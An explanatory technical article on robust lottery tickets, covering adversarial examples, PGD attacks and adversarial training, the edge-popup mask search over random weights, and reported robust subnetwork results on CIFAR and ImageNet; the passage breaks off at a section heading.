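# Robust lottery tickets: adversarially robust subnetworks in random and adversarially trained networks

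## Adversarial training, pruning masks and the two lottery ticket hypotheses

A robust lottery ticket is a sparse part of a neural network that keeps classifying inputs correctly when an attacker tampers with them. Each connection in a network has a weight, a number that training normally adjusts. Deleting a connection, which is the same as setting its weight to zero, also changes the network's output. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) found that deletion alone can make an image classifier robust, even if its weights start out random and are never adjusted. Other researchers let the weights change, and ask whether training against attacks can make a sparse subnetwork as robust as the full network.

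### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as follows. Take a classifier that computes a score $g_k$ for each class and picks the highest, and an image $x$ that it correctly puts in class $c$. With distance measured in the L-infinity norm, an altered image $z$ is an adversarial example if

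$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

The second and third conditions form the threat model, the set of images the attacker may use. The second uses the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, so no value may change by more than the perturbation limit $\epsilon$. The third requires a valid image, with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1.

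Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255, which some papers write as $\epsilon = 8$, therefore lets the attacker raise or lower a value by up to eight steps, about 3 percent of the range, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attacker may change every value in the image at once. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values.

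An attack at 8/255 is enough to defeat an ordinary classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in the normal way. Its natural accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it classified correctly, was 94.80 percent. Its robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly after such an attack, was 0.00 percent.

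### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The attack in that experiment was projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool for both attack and defence. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss, a measure of how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on image $x$ with true label $y$. PGD starts from a random point within the perturbation limit and repeats

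$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves each value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to within $\epsilon$. PGD-20 does this 20 times.

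Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on the data. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights with a low average loss on the worst permitted version of the data:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers use PGD to approximate it. Each training step attacks the current batch of images, then updates the weights using the attacked images instead of the originals. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Their wide network reached 87.3 percent natural accuracy and 45.8 percent robust accuracy under PGD-20. The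 same architecture reaches 95.2 percent natural accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered natural accuracy by about eight points.

Adversarial training also takes more computing time. An ordinary training step runs the network forward once and backward once, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, so the step is equivalent to three forward passes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted 27 for adversarial training with a ten-step attack, nine times as many. Each attack step needs a forward pass and a backward pass that computes gradients for the image but not for the weights. Together these equal two forward passes, so ten steps take 20. One more pass computes the network's scores on the clean image, and the weight update takes the last six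 because their recipe uses both the clean and the attacked image. By the same arithmetic, seven attack steps followed by an ordinary weight update take 17 passes, a little under six times as many as an ordinary step. Fu and colleagues give a range of 3 to 30 times, depending on the number of attack steps.

PGD can overestimate a network's robustness, because a badly chosen step size or vanishing gradients can make it miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make testing more reliable. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically and use different losses; FAB, a gradient attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision; and the Square Attack, which only queries the network and uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly after all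 four. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The difference is smaller for well-made adversarially trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues put robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with a suitable loss about one percentage point above robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

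RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, now scores models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 models listed there for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. They average 87.49 percent natural and 53.44 percent robust accuracy, and the most robust one reaches 93.6 and 75.28 percent. Their natural accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a similar architecture. These figures help in interpreting claims that a subnetwork "matches adversarial training", because the baseline may be a small network from 2018 or a much stronger model.

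### Masks and sparsity

Pruning means deleting connections, and a mask records which ones. For a network with $N$ weights the mask $m$ is a list of $N$ zeros and ones, and the pruned network computes with $m \odot \theta$, each weight multiplied by its mask entry. The remaining ratio is the share of ones, $k/N$ if $k$ weights stay. Sparsity, or pruning rate, is one minus that. At 90 percent sparsity, a ResNet-18 with 11.17 million weights keeps about 1.1 million. (Readers who go back to the early papers should watch for the word: the first lottery ticket paper calls the share that remains the sparsity.)

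Unstructured pruning can remove any individual weight, while structured pruning must remove weights in a pattern, such as whole channels, blocks or columns (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*). Hardware can exploit a missing filter more easily than scattered missing weights, but the pattern leaves less freedom in what to delete. Ye and colleagues compared three schemes on CIFAR-10 while training adversarially, and found that unstructured pruning preserved the most natural and robust accuracy and removing whole filters preserved the least.

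### The lottery ticket hypothesis and its strong version

By 2018, researchers knew that a trained network could lose 90 percent of its weights with little harm, but that the remaining sparse network typically did worse than the original when retrained from new random weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, and reset the rest to the exact values they had before training. When retrained from those original values, the sparse network did as well as the full one.

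Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a dense, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that trains at least as well on its own. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss at training step $j$ with test accuracy $a$. Under the hypothesis, there is a mask $m$ with far fewer ones than the network has weights, such that the subnetwork $m \odot \theta_0$, trained alone from its initial weights in $\theta_0$, reaches its lowest validation loss at step $j' \le j$ with test accuracy $a' \ge a$. Frankle and Carbin called this subnetwork a winning ticket because it had drawn lucky initial weights.

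In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, repeated pruning produced tickets that learned fastest with 21 percent of the weights left and fell back to the original network's accuracy only at 3.6 percent. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random weights. These networks learned more slowly the more they were pruned and lost accuracy after much less pruning, so the pattern of connections alone could not explain the result.

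A year later, in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied the masks from such experiments to untrained networks and did not retrain them. Accuracy on the MNIST digits was almost 40 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected without a mask. Keeping only weights that had ended training large and with their original sign raised accuracy to 80 percent on MNIST and 24 percent on CIFAR-10. Replacing each surviving weight with a constant of the same sign raised it further, to 86 and 41 percent.

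Those masks still carried information from a training run, so Zhou and colleagues froze the random weights and optimized the mask directly by gradient descent. This gave 95.3 percent accuracy on MNIST and 65.4 percent on CIFAR-10. Using signed constants as weights, and rescaling them to make up for the removed ones, raised the best figures to 98.0 and 76.5 percent. Training the same networks normally gave 97.7 and 78.3 percent.

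Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, generalized this into the conjecture that a large enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork that, without any training, is as accurate as a trained network with the same number of weights. This is now known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. They searched for such subnetworks with edge-popup, an algorithm that learns a score for each fixed weight and keeps the highest-scoring ones. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, they kept 30 percent of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50. The resulting subnetwork, with 20.6 million untrained weights, classified 73.3 percent of images correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million.

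The comparison is with a trained network the size of the subnetwork. The full Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1 percent when trained, so the random subnetwork did not match it. On CIFAR-10, a random subnetwork could match the trained full network if that network was wide enough. Accuracy was best with 30 to 70 percent of the weights kept. It was poor when almost none were kept, because too little of the network remained, and when almost all were kept, because the result was still essentially the original random network.

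The two hypotheses are easy to confuse because both concern subnetworks of a random network. In the ordinary hypothesis, a winning ticket is a subnetwork that makes a good starting point for training. A strong lottery ticket is already the finished classifier, and its weights are never trained. Choosing its mask still took labelled data and many rounds of gradient descent in these experiments, and Zhou and colleagues even called masking a form of training.

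Both ideas are several years old, and research on ordinary accuracy has moved beyond asking whether such subnetworks exist. *Double-Scoring* (2026), which calls the two kinds of subnetwork weak and strong tickets, treats the existence of strong tickets as settled and studies how to find them efficiently.

### Why robustness makes sparse subnetworks less likely

A robust classifier usually needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one. It must keep the whole box of images within the perturbation limit of each training image on the same side of the boundary, whereas an ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images themselves. Mądry and colleagues saw the effect in small networks, which collapsed to predicting one fixed class under adversarial training even though ordinary training made them accurate classifiers.

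Ye and colleagues measured where this happens on MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their smallest network reached 98.25 percent natural accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training it scored 11.35 percent, with or without an attack, which is what a network gets by answering "1" to every digit in the test set. Doubling the width did not change this. At four times the original width, adversarial training worked, giving 98.15 percent natural and 91.38 percent robust accuracy. They also found fewer weights near zero in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, which is a problem for any method that deletes the smallest weights.

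Theory partly supports the need for extra capacity. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a family of networks able to fit any set of points robustly must have a larger VC dimension than plain fitting requires. VC dimension is a standard measure of how many different labellings the family can produce. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) shows that robustly fitting $N$ training images of $d$ values each takes a number of weights at most proportional to $Nd$, but robustness on new images can take a number exponential in $d$, or in $k$ if the images lie on a $k$-dimensional surface.

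More encouragingly, *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) shows that memorizing a data set robustly takes no more weights than memorizing it without robustness when the perturbation is small compared with the distance between differently labelled points. Extra weights are needed only as the ratio of perturbation to distance grows. All of these are worst-case results, and none gives a weight count for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

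For the ordinary hypothesis, this means a sparse subnetwork may be too small to train adversarially. The problem seems worse for the strong hypothesis, because Ramanujan and colleagues already needed a random parent network with 69 million weights to match a trained network with 21.8 million. If a robust classifier needs more weights than an ordinary one, the parent should have to be even larger. On this reasoning, one would not expect a standard random network to contain a robust subnetwork with a tenth of its weights.

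However, results from Ye and colleagues show a gap in this reasoning. They started from the MNIST network of four times the width and pruned it during adversarial training until it reached the smallest size, which had scored 11.35 percent. The pruned network kept 96.22 percent natural and 89.41 percent robust accuracy. The smallest network therefore had enough capacity for a robust classifier, but adversarial training from scratch almost never produced one, even when Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights.

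## How a robust subnetwork is searched for in a random network

Ye and colleagues found their small robust classifier on MNIST by pruning a wider network while continuing to train its weights. Fu and colleagues instead gave a network random weights, kept them fixed, and searched only for a mask that makes the network robust. Their search draws on Ramanujan and colleagues' edge-popup algorithm and on HYDRA, a 2020 pruning method that learns a mask for an adversarially trained network and includes robustness in its objective.

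### The objective

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on attacked images over the weights. Fu and colleagues minimize the same loss over the mask:

$$\min_{m}\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(m \odot \theta,\; x_i+\delta,\; y_i), \qquad m \in \{0,1\}^N, \quad \|m\|_0 \le k.$$

Here $\theta$ holds the $N$ random weights, and $\|m\|_0$ counts the 1s in the mask $m$, so at most $k$ weights remain. The inner maximization is the same as in adversarial training, and PGD again approximates it.

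The outer minimization is harder because gradient descent needs values that can change by small amounts, and a mask entry is either 0 or 1. Trying every mask is infeasible because a ResNet-18 has 11.17 million weights, and the number of ways to keep 20 percent of them has about 2.4 million digits.

Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by learning a probability for each weight and sampling a new mask from these probabilities on every forward pass. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that this randomness limited the results. In a large network, two samples almost never produce the same subnetwork, so the gradient estimates are noisy even when the probabilities don't change. Edge-popup avoids sampling by choosing the mask solely from the ranking of real-valued scores, which gradient descent can adjust.

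### One step of the search

Each step takes a batch of labelled images and the current scores, which start out random.

1. The algorithm ranks the weights in each layer by score. The top share, say 20 percent, get a 1 in the mask and the rest get a 0.
2. PGD attacks the batch. It uses the gradients of the masked network, so the attack targets the subnetwork and not the full random network around it.
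3. The masked network classifies the attacked images, and backpropagation computes a gradient for the score of every weight, including the weights that the mask currently deletes.
4. Gradient descent updates all the scores. The next step ranks them again, which may change the mask.

The gradient in stage 3 has to be an approximation. A slight change in one score usually leaves the ranking as it was, so the loss does not change either and the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup therefore uses the straight-through estimator. It applies the hard cut-off when computing the network's output, but computes gradients as if the cut-off were not there and each score passed straight through to the mask. For the connection from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, with weight $w_{uv}$ and score $s_{uv}$, the update is

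$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, w_{uv} Z_u,$$

where $Z_u$ is the output of neuron $u$, $I_v$ is the total input to neuron $v$, and $\eta$ is the step size.

The product $w_{uv} Z_u$ is the signal that the connection carries, or would carry if the mask kept it. The derivative $\partial L / \partial I_v$ measures how the loss changes when the input to $v$ increases slightly. A connection's score rises when its signal lowers the loss and falls when its signal raises the loss. Neuron $u$ computes its output whether or not the connection is in the mask, so the formula also works for deleted connections. If a deleted connection would lower the loss on batch after batch, its score rises until it enters the top group and "pops up" in the subnetwork.

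The formula can also be read as the exact derivative of the loss with respect to a mask entry that is allowed to take values between 0 and 1. It measures the effect of switching a connection on slightly, and the algorithm uses this to decide whether to switch it on completely.

The approximation is used only in the score update. PGD keeps the mask and weights fixed while it differentiates the masked network with respect to the image, so those gradients are exact. The finished subnetwork could still exhibit gradient masking.

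### A worked example

This example uses hypothetical numbers to show one whole step of the search on a single neuron with four inputs. The weights are +1, −1, +1 and −1, their scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the mask keeps two weights. The input is (0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1), the correct output is positive, and the perturbation limit is 0.1.

The mask keeps the first two weights because they have the highest scores, so the output on the clean input is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, which is wrong. The attacker worsens the output to −0.9 by lowering the first input value to 0.1 and raising the second to 1.0. Changing the last two values would not affect the output. If the loss gradient at the output is −1, so that a higher output lowers the loss, and the step size is 0.5, each score changes by half the product of its weight and its attacked input.

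| Weight | Score before | Clean input | Attacked input | Change in score | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| +1 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.40 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

The first and third weights now have the highest scores, so the mask keeps those two. The clean output becomes 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. A new attack can lower both values by 0.1, leaving at least 0.8, so the neuron is right with or without an attack. With all four weights, it would output 0.0 on the clean input and −0.4 under attack. Deleting two connections made the neuron robust on this input without changing any weights.

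In this example, the attack reduces the first score's increase from 0.10 with the clean image to 0.05. For a kept weight of size 1, the attack takes 0.1 off the connection's contribution to the correct answer, so a connection that helps by less than 0.1 on the clean image loses score. In a single neuron, the search therefore favors connections whose contribution is too large for the attacker to cancel. There is no such simple rule in a deep network, where the attacker has to spread one perturbation over many neurons at once.

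Ramanujan and colleagues proved a limited guarantee for swaps like this one. If one connection into a neuron replaces another and the rest of the subnetwork stays the same, the loss on the current batch falls, provided the loss is smooth enough for a linear approximation to hold. The incoming connection $i$ had a lower score than the outgoing connection $j$ before the update and a higher score after it, so its score must have risen by more. By the update rule, this means that

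$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\left(w_{iv} Z_i - w_{jv} Z_j\right) < 0,$$

and the left-hand side is the first-order change in the loss when $i$ replaces $j$. The same argument covers several swaps in one layer.

In a robust search, this guarantee applies only to the images PGD has already attacked, not to the next attack, which PGD computes against the new mask. In the example, the new mask gives 0.9 on the old attacked input but only 0.8 after PGD attacks the new mask. The theorem also does not show that many such steps lead to a good mask, let alone the best one. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) warns that the straight-through estimator can bias and slow the optimization.

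### Settings

On CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100, Fu and colleagues ran the search for 160 epochs, or passes through the training images, with PGD-7 as the attack. They used batches of 256 images and stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten after 80 epochs and again after 120. Each data set has 50,000 training images, so a search takes about 31,000 score updates and 220,000 attack steps.

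For the much larger ImageNet, the search used an attack that needs less computation because it takes a single gradient step from a random starting point within the perturbation limit. It ran for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.256 and declined along a cosine curve. Single-step attacks also worked on CIFAR, but searching with PGD-7 found more robust subnetworks with the same fraction of weights remaining. All of these searches kept the same share of weights in every layer, a simplification that other methods do not make.

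The distribution of the random weights also affects accuracy. Fu and colleagues mostly used the signed Kaiming constant, which gives every weight in a layer a random sign and the same size, $\sqrt{2/n}$ for a layer with $n$ inputs per neuron. Ramanujan and colleagues had introduced this choice and reached 73.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet with it, compared with 67.95 percent when the weights came from a normal distribution with the same variance. Since signed constants in a layer differ only in sign, the search chooses which positive and negative connections to keep and cannot favour large weights over small ones.

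### What "without training" means

Fu and colleagues describe their subnetworks as robust "without any model training". The search does leave the weights unchanged. But like the earlier mask searches, it needs labels and gradient descent, and it also runs an attack at every step, so it would be fair to call it adversarial training of the mask.

The search also takes about as much computation as training the weights. The attack steps are the same, and a score update takes as much computation as a weight update, because the gradient for a score is the gradient for the masked weight multiplied by the weight. With PGD-7 the total is again 17 forward passes, plus the time needed to rank the scores. Memory use is, if anything, higher, since the computer has to hold every weight of the full network and a score for each.

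Fu and colleagues look for robust subnetworks in random networks partly because adversarial training is slow, but their search has the same slow inner loop. Even without attacks, the search takes a lot of computation. *Peek-a-Boo* criticizes edge-popup for this and proposes a wider class of "disguised" subnetworks as an alternative. Its method finds these by pruning a random network and then flipping the signs of some weights, so it drops the condition that weights stay fixed.

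Batch normalization slightly complicates the claim that these subnetworks work "without training". Its layers rescale the signals inside a network, using a scale and a shift that training normally adjusts. Ramanujan and colleagues fixed the scale at 1 and the shift at 0, but batch normalization usually also records the average and variance of the signals it receives, which depend on the data. High accuracy could in principle come partly from those statistics. *Double-Scoring* tests this with a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that has no batch normalization. With only 5,000 training images and about 84 percent of the weights deleted, edge-popup still found subnetworks with 46 to 49 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The experiment involved no attacks, but it shows that a mask alone can raise accuracy well above chance.

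The result of Fu and colleagues is still not trivial, because most work on robust networks assumes that the weights must adapt to the attacks. If a mask over random weights can be robust, then robustness can come from choosing which weights to keep as well as from adjusting their values. Fu and colleagues interpret their results this way, and suggest that the two methods could complement each other. The result does not, however, offer a way to get robustness without adversarial optimization.

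### How much information a mask can hold

A mask may look like a small thing to learn compared with millions of precise weights, but it can store a lot. The number of bits needed to single out one mask among all those that keep $k$ of $N$ weights is

$$\log_2 \binom{N}{k} \approx N\, H(k/N), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The function $H$ is the binary entropy, the average number of bits per mask entry. At a remaining ratio of 20 percent, it equals 0.722, so a mask for 11.17 million weights can hold about 8 million bits, or roughly 1 MB.

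For comparison, the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images amount to about 166,000 bits, so the mask could store them almost 50 times over. An "untrained" subnetwork of this kind therefore has plenty of capacity to memorize its training set. But 8 million bits is an upper limit on what the search learned. It may have learned much less, because many masks produce nearly the same classifier.

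The capacity peaks at a remaining ratio of 50 percent, with one bit per weight, and falls to about 3.2 million bits for this network at 5 percent. Ramanujan and colleagues used the same count to explain why their most accurate subnetworks kept between 30 and 70 percent of the weights, a range with more subnetworks to choose from. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of candidates does not measure how many of them are good or how easily gradient descent finds them.

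The mask is also small. Uncompressed, at one bit per weight, it takes up 1.4 MB, about 3 percent of the 45 MB needed for the same number of 32-bit weights. Fu and colleagues also give a figure of about 3 percent for the overhead of storing masks. A computer can regenerate the random weights from the seed of its random number generator, so the seed and the mask are enough to reconstruct the subnetwork. The same random network can also serve several tasks, with a separate mask for each.

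### Search methods from 2025 and 2026

Edge-popup requires choosing each layer's remaining ratio in advance, and its straight-through gradient is only an approximation. Researchers have proposed several replacements, mostly to address these two weaknesses. Three recent papers take different approaches, but all three measure only natural accuracy, so it is unknown whether their methods would find more robust subnetworks than Fu and colleagues' search.

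*Double-Scoring* deals with the remaining ratio, which can be set separately for each layer. Even a three-layer network with 950 weights allows more than 18 million combinations of ratios. In a test on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6 to 84.4 percent depending on the ratios.

The proposed solution adds extra scores to each layer, equal in number to the weights but not attached to any of them. The algorithm ranks these together with the weights' own scores and selects the top half. The mask keeps only the weights whose scores are selected, so the layer stays dense if the weights' scores take most of the top places and becomes sparse if the extra scores do. Any mask is possible, because the extra scores can fill the remaining places. The extra scores receive no gradient and act as a fixed threshold for the weights' scores.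 Each search took 101 seconds in the FashionMNIST test, almost the same as with edge-popup.

Double-scoring's accuracy gains over edge-popup largely disappear at equal sparsity. With a target of 90 percent sparsity on FashionMNIST, double-scoring reached 82.7 percent accuracy and edge-popup 77.7 percent, but double-scoring had removed only 81.3 percent of the weights, which left a subnetwork nearly twice as large. When double-scoring reached 90 percent sparsity, its accuracy was 78.0 percent, about the same as edge-popup's. In one CIFAR-10 comparison at equal sparsity, edge-popup reached 49.1 percent and double-scoring 45.7 percent. Double-scoring has the advantage of finding a workable ratio for each layer by itself, though the user still has to set one overall ratio to reach high sparsity. Its masks are no better than those of edge-popup with well-chosen ratios.

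Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, did away with the straight-through estimator. They multiplied each fixed weight by a gate that can take any value from 0 to 1 during the search:

$$z = \max(0, \min(1, \mu + \xi)), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Gradient descent adjusts $\mu$, and the search adds fresh random noise $\xi$ at each step. The gate changes smoothly between 0 and 1, so its gradient in that range can be computed exactly. The noise lets closed gates reopen. With the standard deviation of 0.5 that Tsayag and Lindenbaum used, a gate with $\mu = -0.5$ still opens about 16 percent of the time, and the gradient it then receives can raise $\mu$.

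This method controls sparsity with a penalty in the loss rather than a fixed number of remaining weights. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the expected number of open gates, $\sum \Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser subnetwork. At the end of the search, the method removes the noise and keeps the weights with $\mu > 0$.

On CIFAR-10, Tsayag and Lindenbaum reported 88 percent accuracy for a random Wide ResNet-50 with 90.5 percent of its weights deleted. Edge-popup reached the same accuracy at 50 percent sparsity, so they concluded that their method achieves nearly twice the sparsity. They did not list a result for edge-popup at 90 percent sparsity, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy it would lose there. They used the word "robustness" for a test in which they shrank the base network to 20 percent of its size,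 not for resistance to attacks.

Unlike edge-popup, this search uses noise that changes the network at every pass. In a robust version, seven PGD steps would therefore attack seven slightly different networks, and the update would use an eighth. Holding the noise fixed within each training step would avoid this problem, but the attack would be specific to one random draw of the noise.

In *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms*, Schönberger, Zorn and colleagues (2025) searched for masks with a genetic algorithm, without using gradients. They started with 100 random masks and measured each one's performance on labelled training data. In every generation, they combined about 30 percent of the masks with partners from the best 30 percent to form new masks, copied about 10 percent with one bit flipped, and added some new random masks. They kept the best 100, using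 sparsity to break ties in performance. After the last generation, they removed any remaining weight whose removal did not reduce accuracy.

The genetic search did better than edge-popup on three artificial data sets of points in a plane. It did worse on small images of handwritten digits in ten classes, with 94.0 percent accuracy compared with 97.0 for edge-popup and 98.1 for ordinary training. The masks for the digits had 5,550 bits, the most in any of the tests. A mask for ResNet-18 has about 2,000 times as many, so flipping one bit at a time would hardly change it.

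Selecting for robust accuracy would take more computation, because the search evaluates the whole population in each generation and would have to attack every image separately for every mask. With PGD-7, one evaluation would take as much computation as 15 forward passes instead of one. PGD would also require gradients, which the search method was designed to avoid. A gradient-free attack such as the Square Attack would not, but it needs many queries per image.

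## Robust scratch tickets on CIFAR and ImageNet

Fu and colleagues searched for subnetworks in ResNet-18 and WideResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on ImageNet. WideResNet-32 is deeper than ResNet-18 and has many more channels per layer. They called the resulting subnetworks robust scratch tickets and compared them with adversarially trained dense networks. The main test was the PGD-20 attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on the CIFAR data sets. They used three random seeds, each of which gives a network different random weights, so a result that holds for all three does not depend on one lucky set of weights.

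A year earlier, in *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) had found a subnetwork with 43.5 percent robust accuracy inside an ordinarily trained network whose overall robust accuracy was zero. The work of Fu and colleagues was new in that it used random weights.

### Tickets and dense networks on CIFAR-10

In ResNet-18, a ticket with 20 percent of the random weights, about 2.2 million, was 2.08 points below the adversarially trained dense network in robust accuracy and 2.43 points below it in natural accuracy. For scale, *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that a dense ResNet-18 trained with PGD-7 had 50.69 percent robust accuracy under a 50-step attack with ten restarts, and 82.46 percent natural accuracy. A two-point loss from that level would leave about 96 percent of the robust accuracy.

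A ticket with 10 percent of WideResNet-32's weights did beat a dense network, but that network was ResNet-18, not WideResNet-32. The ticket's robust accuracy was 1.14 points higher and its natural accuracy 1.72 points higher. In its usual form, ten times the standard width, WideResNet-32 has about 46 million weights, so the ticket would have about 4.6 million, less than half as many as ResNet-18.

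The WideResNet-32 ticket's robust accuracy is 3.22 points higher than the ResNet-18 ticket's. Part of the gain may come from having about twice as many weights, and part from searching a larger network. Ramanujan and colleagues separated these two effects for natural accuracy by widening the parent network while keeping the number of remaining weights fixed, and accuracy still rose.

### Why accuracy falls at both ends

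Fu and colleagues varied the fraction of weights that the search kept, and accuracy fell when this fraction was too high or too low. In *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran a similar search on a ResNet-34 whose weights were all +1 or −1, and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. When every layer kept the same fraction of its weights, robust accuracy was 42.85 percent with half of the weights left, 43.23 percent with a fifth and 41.12 percent with a twentieth. It fell to 34.57 percent with 1 percent left and 20.56 percent with 0.2 percent left.

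Small layers are the first to have too few weights. The first layer of such a network has 3 input channels, 64 output channels and 3-by-3 kernels, for a total of 1,728 weights. At a remaining ratio of 1 percent, 17 are left, so at least 47 of the 64 output channels receive no input from the image. Liu and colleagues add that the search becomes unstable in such small layers because swapping a single weight changes the output a great deal.

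Keeping too many weights leaves random ones that the search cannot remove. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping half of all weights, with the same number in every layer that had enough. The smaller layers kept all their weights and were therefore completely random. Robust accuracy was 2.16 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing, which is possible because an attacker pushes images towards wrong classes.

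Liu and colleagues point out that robust accuracy peaked with 20 percent of the weights left, whereas natural accuracy in the earlier work of Ramanujan and colleagues peaked at 50 percent. They connect this with evidence that adversarial training encourages sparse kernels. But robust accuracy differed by only 0.38 points between 20 and 50 percent, and they did not report error bars.

There is a simple reason to expect robustness to favor fewer weights. Take a first-layer neuron that keeps $k$ weights of size $c$ with random signs. An attacker can shift its total input by up to

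$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, c\, k,$$

but the typical size of the clean signal grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, because positive and negative terms partly cancel. The attacker's influence relative to the signal therefore grows with $\sqrt{k}$. Keeping 5 of 27 weights would reduce it by a factor of 2.3. This is only a rough guide, since the search looks for weights whose signals add up instead of cancelling.

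### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues compared tickets from ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with a dense, adversarially trained ResNet-18. The ResNet-101 ticket kept about a quarter of its parent's weights and beat the dense network by 3.56 points at a perturbation limit of 2/255. The ResNet-50 ticket did worse than the dense ResNet-18.

Fu and colleagues include no dense network with the same architecture as a ticket in their comparison. Wong and colleagues trained a dense ResNet-50 that can fill this gap, using the same general kind of single-step attack that Fu and colleagues used in their ImageNet search.

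| Network | Weights used | Weights trained? | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-18 (Fu and colleagues) | about 11 million | Yes | 37.09% |
| ResNet-101 ticket (Fu and colleagues) | 10.62 million | No | 40.65% |
| Dense ResNet-50 (Wong and colleagues) | about 25 million | Yes | 43.46% |

The ResNet-50 ticket scored below 37.09 percent, more than six points behind the dense ResNet-50. Even the ticket from the much larger ResNet-101 was almost three points behind. The training recipes differ, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the differences do not obviously favor the dense network. Wong and colleagues trained the dense network for only 15 epochs, compared with 100 for the mask search, and tested it with 50 attack steps.

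Ordinary accuracy follows the same pattern. Ramanujan and colleagues found that a random ResNet-50 with 30 percent of its weights left reached 68.6 percent on ImageNet, 7.5 points below the trained ResNet-50. The equivalent subnetwork of ResNet-101 reached 72.3 percent. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of ImageNet, because networks of a practical size have less spare capacity on it than on CIFAR-10, which leaves the search less to choose from.

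### What "comparable size" compares

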